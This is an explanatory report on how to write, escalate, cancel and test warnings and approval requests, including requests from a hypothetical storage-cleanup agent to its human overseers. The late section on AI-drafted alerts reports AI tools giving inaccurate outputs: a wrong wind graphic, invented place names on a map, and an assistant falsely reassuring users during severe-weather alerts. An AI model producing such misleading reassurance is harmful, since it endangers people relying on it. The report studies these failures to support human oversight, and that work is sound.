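The city manager advises people to treat the next phone alert as a reason to act, but also to check the radio and the city's own channels. This makes sense if people check while already on their way uphill. Someone who waits at home for a second source could lose the time the alert was meant to give them.

A message can shorten milling by answering people's questions in advance, as the longest radiation warning seemed to do. People will probably still feel some urge to check, because a sender can be mistaken in a long message too. The message should therefore also name a source where people can confirm it, and the sender should update that source before sending the alert.

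On 17 January 2026, Denver sent a phone alert about a barricaded person before posting about it online, which was the wrong order. The alert told residents to look at the police department's X account. According to CBS News' *Denver officials tried to send a shelter-in-place alert* (2026), the city's public safety department first posted about the alert more than 40 minutes after phones sounded, and some people had to log in to read the post.

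An engineer who receives the storage agent's warning may wonder who owns the volume and whether a colleague is already dealing with it. The agent could answer both questions by adding two sentences: "Maria owns this volume and is on leave until Monday. Nobody else has received this request."

### How much time a person needs

The best measurements of response time come from cars that drive themselves part of the time. When such a car can't handle a situation, it signals the driver to take over. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard, and the takeover time is how long the driver takes to steer, brake or otherwise resume control.

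The main early synthesis is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration, not just a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

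Designers can't treat the three-second average as the time drivers need, because some drivers take longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that times also varied more in the conditions where the average was longer. Response times also depend partly on how much time drivers have, and a fast response can be a poor one. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds reacted sooner than those given seven but generally handled the takeover worse.

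Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis of 51 experiments examined the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing something else, especially if it used the same resources as driving, such as the eyes. The evidence that shorter time budgets hurt performance was weak. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no clear effect, perhaps because they had no time to use it. The experiment with spoken directions suggests that a single useful word may still help.

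These figures in seconds don't apply to an engineer with a cloud-storage problem, who may need several minutes just to find the right account. But the difference between responding and being ready to decide probably still applies. An engineer can press "Acknowledge" in two seconds but then need six minutes to investigate.

A time limit should therefore be based on records of how long people take to decide, including the slow cases. Suppose half of a team's decisions arrive within 10 minutes and 95% within 40. With a 10-minute limit, half of all requests would expire before a decision arrived, compared with one in 20 with a 40-minute limit.

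UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, also sets out what a car must do if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car has to keep driving while it waits. If the driver still hasn't taken over, generally after at least 10 seconds, it slows to a controlled stop.

### When nobody answers

Public documents about AI agents rarely describe what happens next so clearly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 of them. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Seven documents described escalation clearly, 43 described it partially, 10 were unclear, and three indicated that there was none. Shi and DiFranzo argue that handing a problem to a person means little unless it is clear what triggers the handoff, who receives it, what evidence they get and whether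 it stops the agent.

Customers choosing an agent have to rely on documents like these, and from most of them they could not tell whether the agent waits or goes ahead when a request is unanswered. The count doesn't show that most agents escalate badly, because companies may have procedures they don't publish and many of the papers were about something else. Also, one person did most of the classifying, and no second reader checked it for consistency.

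The two outcomes are very different, so the company should decide in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that no action go ahead until every relevant check has cleared it, so silence counts as a refusal. Tallam also lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or blocking an action: the system can pause the agent, escalate to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, defer it until some condition holds, or reverse it afterwards.

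Hospital laboratories have had to work out whom to contact next when nobody answers. Under the procedure in PathologyOutlines' *Laboratory Administration & Management of Pathology Practices*, staff first call the doctor who ordered the test, then try other numbers in the same department. If nobody picks up, they page the department and wait 10 minutes for a reply before calling someone else. Automated systems typically hand over to a person when an alert goes unanswered. Liebow describes alerts that revert to manual notification if nobody acknowledges them in time.

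Many laboratories have no such plan. Of the 69 in the Nigerian survey, only 18 had a way to deal with an unreachable caregiver, and 40 set no time limit for passing on a critical result. A plan also fails if the contact list is wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes delays in which the laboratory called the wrong doctor or the wrong number. One remedy is to let recipients refuse messages that aren't for them. *how do we utilize information technology to reduce telephone call* describes an application for critical results that requires the provider to acknowledge or refuse each message, so the laboratory doesn't have to guess why nobody replied.

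The storage agent could follow a similar plan. Suppose the company's system will erase billing-archive at 6 p.m., and at 3 p.m. the agent discovers that the archive may hold the only copy of the customers' backups. Some erasures are legally required, so the company doesn't let its agents postpone them freely. But it lets its software postpone an erasure by 24 hours if nobody has decided by 5:30.

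| Time | If nobody has decided |
|---|---|
| 3:00 p.m. | The agent asks the engineer on duty whether to postpone the erasure. It leaves billing-archive alone and carries on with unrelated volumes. |
| 3:10 | If the engineer has not acknowledged the request, the system phones. |
| 3:20 | If there is still no acknowledgement, the request goes to the backup engineer, with a note that the first has not answered. |
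| 3:40 | If someone acknowledged the request but has not decided, the system reminds them and also asks the backup engineer. |
| 4:30 | The request goes to the storage manager. |
| 5:30 | The software postpones the erasure until 6 p.m. tomorrow and checks that the storage system shows the new time. |
| 5:35 | Everyone who received the request learns what the software did and when the new deadline is. |

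An acknowledgement here delays the next step but doesn't end the process. Otherwise the engineer in the meeting could silence the phone, forget the alert and leave everyone else believing that someone was handling the problem. Once two people have the request, each may also assume that the other is dealing with it, so the screen should show who has taken responsibility.

If each of the three people has an 80% chance of answering in time, independently of the others, at least one will answer 99.2% of the time. With 500 such requests a year, four would go unanswered. The true number would probably be higher, because a network failure or a company meeting could make all three unreachable at once. The software that postpones the erasure should therefore not depend on the same network or on the agent still running.

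Keeping the volume is a good default because it costs little and someone can still delete it tomorrow. But the default has to suit the action. If a customer has a legal right to have the data erased by tonight, keeping it could be an offense, and the company would need someone on call who can decide. Waiting can also cause harm, as it did when Waymo cars held up traffic while they waited for answers. And if engineers learn that nothing bad happens when they ignore a request, they may answer fewer of them. Postponing the question for 24 hours limits this, since it comes back the next day.

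### Washington's false tsunami sirens

About 18 minutes after the earthquake that set off phones in Unalaska, tsunami sirens sounded by mistake in Washington State. The National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for part of Alaska, but none was in effect in Washington. A state agency spokesperson quoted in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) said that well-meaning staff saw the Alaska warning and activated the sirens "before fully understanding" it.

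The state's practice was to use the sirens only when Washington was under a tsunami warning. The sirens' standard recording announces that the National Weather Service has issued a tsunami warning and tells people on the coast to move to higher ground. The Service had issued a warning, but for somewhere else. The staff may also have thought the warning covered Washington, the same mistake that the recording then passed on to the public.

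The staff had time to check. According to a state study reported by OPB, several towns on the Washington coast would have more than three hours before the first waves arrived, even after a magnitude 9.2 earthquake off Alaska's Kodiak Island. A five-minute call to the tsunami center would have taken less than 3% of that time. An earthquake just off Washington would leave far less time, which may be why the staff were inclined to act before checking.

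The local newsletter seagullsentinal, in *The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*, gives the most detailed timeline:

- 7:07 p.m. The earthquake strikes.
- About 7:25. The sirens start, and sound on and off until about 7:50.
- 8:03. The state posts that there is no tsunami threat.
- 9:18. Pacific County posts an explanation.

The state's post came about 38 minutes after the sirens started, roughly as long as Hawaii took to send a correction to phones in 2018. By then many people had left home. In Ocean Shores, traffic came to a standstill, and a resident told KIRO 7 that other drivers had gone the wrong way down roads to get out (*False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026). Another resident heard the announcement repeatedly but couldn't make out the words.

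When tsunami sirens were activated by accident on the Washington coast, people who evacuated received no equally prominent message that they could go home. *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*, from FOX 13 Seattle, reports complaints that no phone alert explained the sirens or said when it was safe. Officials were also seeking information, and a county sheriff wrote that everyone was taking phone calls and contacting the state to work out what had happened. Sen's *Tsunami sirens accidentally activated along Washington state coastline, prompting evacuations* reports that the Weather Service's Seattle office did state that there was no threat to the coast, but people had to find that statement for themselves.

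Pacific County later explained that "there was never a threat, so there was no information to gather." But to the newsletter's writer, who was parked on a hill, "no threat" was the information people there were waiting for.

A cancellation can also protect people's trust if it explains why the warning was reasonable. In December 2024 the tsunami center warned part of the California coast after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, then canceled the warning about an hour later. Dave Snider, the center's warning coordinator, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why massive California tsunami alert was issued — then soon cancelled*, 2024) that waiting for proof of a wave would have left too little time to escape, and that people who evacuated "did the right thing". Washington's agency couldn't honestly offer the same explanation, but it admitted the mistake and promised a review, which is probably the best substitute.

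### Denver's "all clear"

Denver's two phone-alert errors in 2026 show how hard it is to send a correction to the right people. The January alert was meant for homes within two blocks of a barricaded person, but a software fault sent it across the city. Staff realized this when their own phones went off, and canceled the alert to stop it from spreading further.

Canceling Denver's shelter-in-place alert made it harder to correct. Andrew Dameron, who runs the city's emergency call center, told Denver7 that after canceling an alert, his staff can no longer send an update only to the people who received it (*Here’s what caused that shelter-in-place alert that left thousands of Denverites confused*, 2026). They could have sent a new message to the whole city, but they sent nothing to phones because they feared it would confuse everyone who had not seen the first one.

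In April the city sent an alert to a small area and then an "all clear" to everyone, as they had feared. One resident quoted in Denver7's *Denver 911 investigates why a localized emergency alert was mistakenly pushed citywide* wondered what was clear and why the first alert had never arrived. Dameron did not yet know whether software or a person was at fault. CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say* later reported that an official had sent the message citywide by accident.

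The best remedy is software that stores the list or area of recipients and sends any update to exactly the same people. Until Denver has that, a cancellation has to make sense to someone who never saw the original. For example:

> Denver Police: The 7:57 p.m. alert to stay indoors was meant only for homes within two blocks of 2495 S. Vine St. If you are anywhere else, you do not need to do anything. If you did not get that alert, ignore this message.

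This would still have disturbed people who had heard nothing. But the January alert reached phones as far as eight miles away, so leaving its recipients to wonder was probably worse.

### Cancelling the storage agent's request

Suppose the storage agent gets access to the archive account at 3:25 p.m. and finds another copy of the backups. The engineer on duty and the backup engineer have both received its request by then. "Resolved, no action needed" would be a poor cancellation, because the engineers could take it to mean that the agent had saved the volume, when the system is still going to erase it at 6 p.m. A clearer version would be:

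> Canceled: You no longer need to decide whether to postpone tonight's erasure of billing-archive. The agent found another copy of the customers' backups in the archive account and restored a test file from it. The system will erase billing-archive at 6 p.m. as planned.

The software should send this to everyone who received the request, including anyone an engineer forwarded it to through the system. It should also disable the buttons on the original request, so that someone who opens it at 5 p.m. can't answer a question that no longer applies. If an engineer postponed the erasure before 3:25, that decision should stand until a person changes it, and the last sentence should give the new erasure time.

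A cancellation needs as much checking as the original warning. If the agent is wrong about the second copy, it has persuaded two engineers not to protect the only one. The message mentions the test file for this reason, and the company might reasonably keep billing-archive for another day anyway.

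## Testing whether people understand and act correctly

The person who writes a warning is a poor judge of whether it is clear, because they already know what it means. A company that has drafted a request for its storage agent to send needs to find out how engineers who did not help write it understand it.

### A comprehension test, step by step

Designers of safety signs have done this for decades. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) sets out the international method, ISO 9186-1, and the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) is a script for testing American safety symbols. Both deal with pictures, but the same steps suit a written message:

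1. Recruit people who will really use it. The 1991 protocol asks for industrial workers and older people. For the storage agent, these are the engineers on the duty roster, including the newest ones and those who read English as a second language.
2. Show it in context. ISO prefers a photograph of the place where the sign will hang, as long as the photograph doesn't give away the meaning. The engineers could see the request on a phone, below the usual progress reports.
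3. Ask what it means, and then what they would do. People answer in their own words, because a list of options would give them hints.
4. Score each answer as right or wrong, and count critical confusions separately. A critical confusion is an answer opposite to the intended meaning, such as taking a "no exit" sign for an exit.

Vague answers count as wrong. For a picture of a hand and gears, the protocol's example of a poor answer gives "gears and hand" as the meaning and "be careful" as the action. A good answer is that moving gears could injure you, so you should keep your hand away from the machine.

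Suppose the company asks its engineers what will happen if they press "Delete billing-archive":

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "The volume goes for good, and it might be our last copy of the backups." | Correct |
| "It tidies up the storage." | Wrong, because it is too vague |
| "The agent deletes everything else on the list too." | Wrong, but likely to make the engineer more careful |
| "It removes a spare copy, and the original is safe." | Critical confusion |

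People taking the ISO test are told to write "Don't know" if they can't assign a meaning, while those given the 1991 script are told to guess. ISO's rule is better for testing an approval request because it separates engineers who know they are unsure from those who are confidently wrong.

The protocol also gives a pass mark, taken from what was then a draft of the American standard ANSI Z535.3. At least 85% of answers should be correct, and no more than 5% should be critical confusions. Under ISO's method, the committee that adopts a symbol decides what percentage of correct answers is enough. The current edition of the American standard dates from 2022, and ISO is drafting a replacement for its 2014 method, so a company that has to comply should check the latest texts.

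The 85% threshold is not strict either. Under the protocol, the symbols for radiation, biohazards and lasers were expected to fall short of it with the general public, because few people encounter these hazards. *On Your Mark*, published by In Compliance Magazine, describes the American standards as guidelines that leave many gray areas, including how to test comprehension.

A 5% rate of critical confusions would be too high for the storage agent. If there is a 20% chance that a volume holds the only copy of the backups, and a 5% chance that the engineer takes the request to mean the opposite and deletes the volume, the expected loss is $500 per request.

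### How many people to test

If 17 of 20 engineers answer correctly, the score is 85%. With so few people, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 95%, so the message could be very clear or often misunderstood. If 170 of 200 answer correctly, the score is the same but the interval narrows to between 79% and 89%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 85%, the company would need about 180 correct answers out of 200.

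Critical confusions are harder to rule out because they are rarer. If 10% of engineers would take a message to mean the opposite of what it says, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 in the test will. The company would have to test 59 people without finding any critical confusions to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 5%.

Few companies can spare that many engineers. A test with 20 engineers is still worth running, because it has an 88% chance of revealing any given misreading that affects one person in 10. The company can then fix the wording and test it on new people, but it shouldn't report "85% understood" as a precise measurement.

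Answers alone don't show where a reader went wrong. Researchers at the University at Albany's Emergency and Risk Communication Message Testing Laboratory also track people's eye movements and ask them to think aloud as they read. An eye tracker could show, for example, that engineers never look at the line about the archive account.

### Google's browser warnings

People can obey a warning that they don't understand. The clearest evidence comes from Google's 2013 and 2015 research on SSL warnings, the full-page warnings that a web browser shows when it can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right website. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set it up incorrectly.

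In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during real use of Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings, although laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore such warnings. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings. The warnings' design may not explain the whole gap between the browsers, because Firefox normally saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning every time.

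Google then tried to write a better SSL warning for Chrome. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues removed the technical terms, replacing "certificate" and "security credentials" with "Attackers might be trying to steal your information". They also made the safe choice a bright blue button, and people who wanted to proceed had to click "Advanced" to find the link.

The new text was only slightly easier to understand. In a survey, people saw one of the warnings and were asked whether ignoring it while checking their email might let malicious software onto their computer or let a hacker read their email. The second answer is correct, and 49% of those who saw the new text chose it, compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. When the warning was about a bank's website, only 18% of those who saw the new text correctly answered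 that a hacker could see their bank statements. Most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

The researchers also tested the warnings on people using early versions of Chrome, and measured how many turned back:

| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

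The new text alone made almost no difference, whereas the new layout added 26 percentage points. After Google released the gray version, the share of ordinary users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the increase. The researchers had expected yellow to work better than gray, which is a good reason to test such choices instead of relying on intuition.

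The survey and the field experiment had different participants, so they can't show whether people who understood the warning were more likely to obey it. Google also didn't know which warnings were about real attacks, so it couldn't tell how many of the extra people who turned back had avoided an attacker and how many had given up on a harmless website.

### Whether to steer people who do not understand

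Felt and colleagues would have preferred people to understand the warning, but they defend steering those who don't towards turning back. Chrome users made half of their decisions about SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is too quick to weigh an explanation. Turning back is usually only a minor inconvenience, and anyone determined to continue still can.

But steering works only if the designer knows which choice is safe. When a warning is false, the extra click gets in the way of someone who is right to proceed. Some people will also look for a way around it. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants found Firefox's warning too complicated and asked to switch browsers. Felt and colleagues monitored Chrome's help pages and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link to proceed, but people who changed browsers instead wouldn't have complained there.

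A software company that wants its agent to run without interruption could use the same techniques to encourage approval, for example by making "Approve" the bright blue button.

The company asks the engineer because the engineer may know something the agent doesn't. If the engineer just presses whichever button stands out, the company might as well have the software refuse every such request automatically, which would be cheaper and more consistent.

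Steering operators toward one choice therefore seems reasonable when that choice does little harm and can be reversed, and the other choice doesn't meet both conditions. The storage agent's request can usually highlight "Keep billing-archive". If the law requires the company to erase the data tonight, either choice could do harm, so the buttons should look the same.

### Rehearsing the decision

Before the message goes into use, the company can watch engineers respond to it in a simulated shift that includes other work, plenty of routine messages, and a few requests they ought to refuse. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four interfaces is a good model for scoring the responses, because it measured understanding and decisions separately and the researchers knew the right answer to every request. A simulation can also reveal responses that are too strong or too weak, such as pilots overreacting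 to "Level off", which a question about meaning would miss.

People behave differently when nothing is at stake. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 57 people logged in to a bank's website and saw an SSL warning. Overall, 53% clicked through it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

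It helps if people don't know what the test is about. In a third experiment, 60 people thought they were in a shopping study. The researchers sent them imitation scam emails, and anyone who clicked on the link saw a browser warning. Firefox's warning stopped everyone from entering their details on the fake site. Of the people who saw one of Internet Explorer's two warnings, 45% fell for the scam when the warning blocked the page and 90% when it didn't.

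### Monitoring the message in use

Once the agent is running, the company can collect figures automatically, but most of them have more than one explanation:

| Finding | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers approve 97% of requests | They don't read them | 97% of the requests are safe |
| They answer most requests within three seconds | They don't read them | The requests are short and familiar |
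| They override half of the agent's recommendations | They don't trust the agent | Half of the recommendations are wrong |

The override rate is the share of recommendations or warnings that people decide against. Clicking through a browser warning is one kind of override. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who does this may not have read the warning, or may have read it and correctly decided that it was false. They did find that a fifth of the people who clicked through in Firefox turned off the option to remember the exception permanently, which is a sign of some thought.

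Response times are more informative when the company compares them with reading times. The full request about billing-archive takes about half a minute to read, so an engineer who approves it in three seconds can't have read it all.

The same approval rate can hide a large difference between people. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. One reads every request carefully, and the other refuses 30 at random:

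| | Careful engineer | Random engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 100% | About 3% |

The engineers differ in the last two rows, but the company can't fill in those rows from real work because it doesn't know which requests were dangerous until something goes wrong. It can fill them in by mixing in test requests whose correct answers it already knows, as Anthropic did when it measured how often testers refused a dangerous command.

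The software has to intercept the engineer's answer to a test request, so that approving a test deletion doesn't delete anything, and then tell the engineer that it was a test. Some of the tests should be harmless requests that look suspicious. Otherwise, an engineer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when.

If an engineer refuses 17 of 20 dangerous test requests, the interval is again 64% to 95%, so the company should combine results from several months or several people before drawing conclusions. Frequent tests make danger seem more common than it is. This may keep engineers alert, but their scores will overstate how well they would do without the tests.

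When many people miss the same test request, testers should suspect the message first. The 1991 script reminds participants that the test is evaluating the symbols, not them, and engineers should be told the same.

### Alerts drafted by AI

Comprehension tests can't show whether a message is true. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports an example from Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a local emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast, and published the result. "It did what he wanted it to do," Myers said, "but it was not meteorologically accurate."

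The manager was trying to get people to focus on the risk in his county, and a vivid graphic can do that even if it shows the winds in the wrong place. But making a wrong graphic clearer only leads more people to believe the mistake. The fault was in the chatbot's graphic, and other kinds of AI did well in the same storm. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's forecasting model predicted from the start that Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted that it would head toward Louisiana.

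The US National Weather Service had a similar problem in January 2026, when a local office used AI to draw the base map for a wind forecast in Idaho. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and lighter gusts at "Whata Bod", neither of which exists. A comprehension test might not have revealed the error, because a reader could have correctly answered every question about what the map showed.

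Clarity and accuracy need separate checks, preferably by different people. A forecaster can compare each place, time and hazard in an alert with the official forecast, but knows too much to judge whether the public will understand it. Members of the public can judge that, but they can't tell whether the details are correct. If somebody rewords the alert to make it clearer, the forecaster should check it again. *CrisiText* (2025), which collected warning messages for training AI models, also compared messages for clarity and, separately, for how well they followed official guidelines. A message can follow the guidelines and still be false, so the facts would need a third check.

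Automated checks can miss most errors. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested an AI assistant on real cases, some with an official weather alert in force. When the assistant couldn't see the alerts, 38% of its replies wrongly suggested that conditions were calm. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see them didn't lower the rate, which was 45%. A program that searched for telltale phrases caught only four of the 57 false reassurances that people found, possibly because none of the replies explicitly denied that there was an alert.

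Giving the assistant the alerts removed the false reassurances, but with a simple set of instructions it then raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases from quiet days. An agency that tested it only on dangerous days would have missed these alarms and concluded that the alerts had solved the problem.

Someone also has to be responsible for these checks. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of an AI language tool at an American emergency call center, attributes risky deployments to misconceptions about the technology combined with gaps in accountability. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but experts think its use is already widespread. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule that requires two checks, because people who hide their use of a chatbot can't ask a colleague to check its output.

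In two experiments with 599 people in China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When an official publishes a chatbot's draft under the agency's name, people give the draft that extra trust even if it contains mistakes, so the agency's reputation is also at stake.

### What European law requires

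The European Union's AI Act makes human understanding a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. A storage cleanup agent would probably fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

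- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

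Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment signed in July 2026 and published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that the delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards. A separate duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies.

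The article contains no comprehension test or pass mark, and people can know about automation bias without being any better at resisting it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Google's experiment supports the point about design, since the new layout changed far more decisions than the new explanation did. The organization that uses the system largely controls the setting, so a provider can explain automation bias well in its manual and still be unable to stop a customer from giving one engineer 500 requests a day.
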